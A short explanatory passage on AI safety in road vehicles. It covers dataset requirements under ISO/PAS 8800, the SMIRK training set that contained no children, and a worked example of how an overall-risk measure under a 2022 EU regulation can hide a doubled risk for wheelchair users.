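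Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, developers should set requirements for their datasets, check that the data meet them, and keep the data up to date. Such requirements need to cover each part of a dataset separately. For example, SMIRK's data were balanced by age overall, but the training set contained no children.

A system that satisfies the EU's definition of safety could still put one group at greater risk. The 2022 regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an increase in overall risk for occupants and other road users, compared with a human driver in similar conditions. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the people at risk, everyone starts with the same risk, and an automated car doubles it for wheelchair users while cutting it by 20% for everyone else. The overall risk falls by almost 19%. A safety case that reported only this total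 would show an improvement, and the manufacturer would need separate results for wheelchair users to discover the problem.
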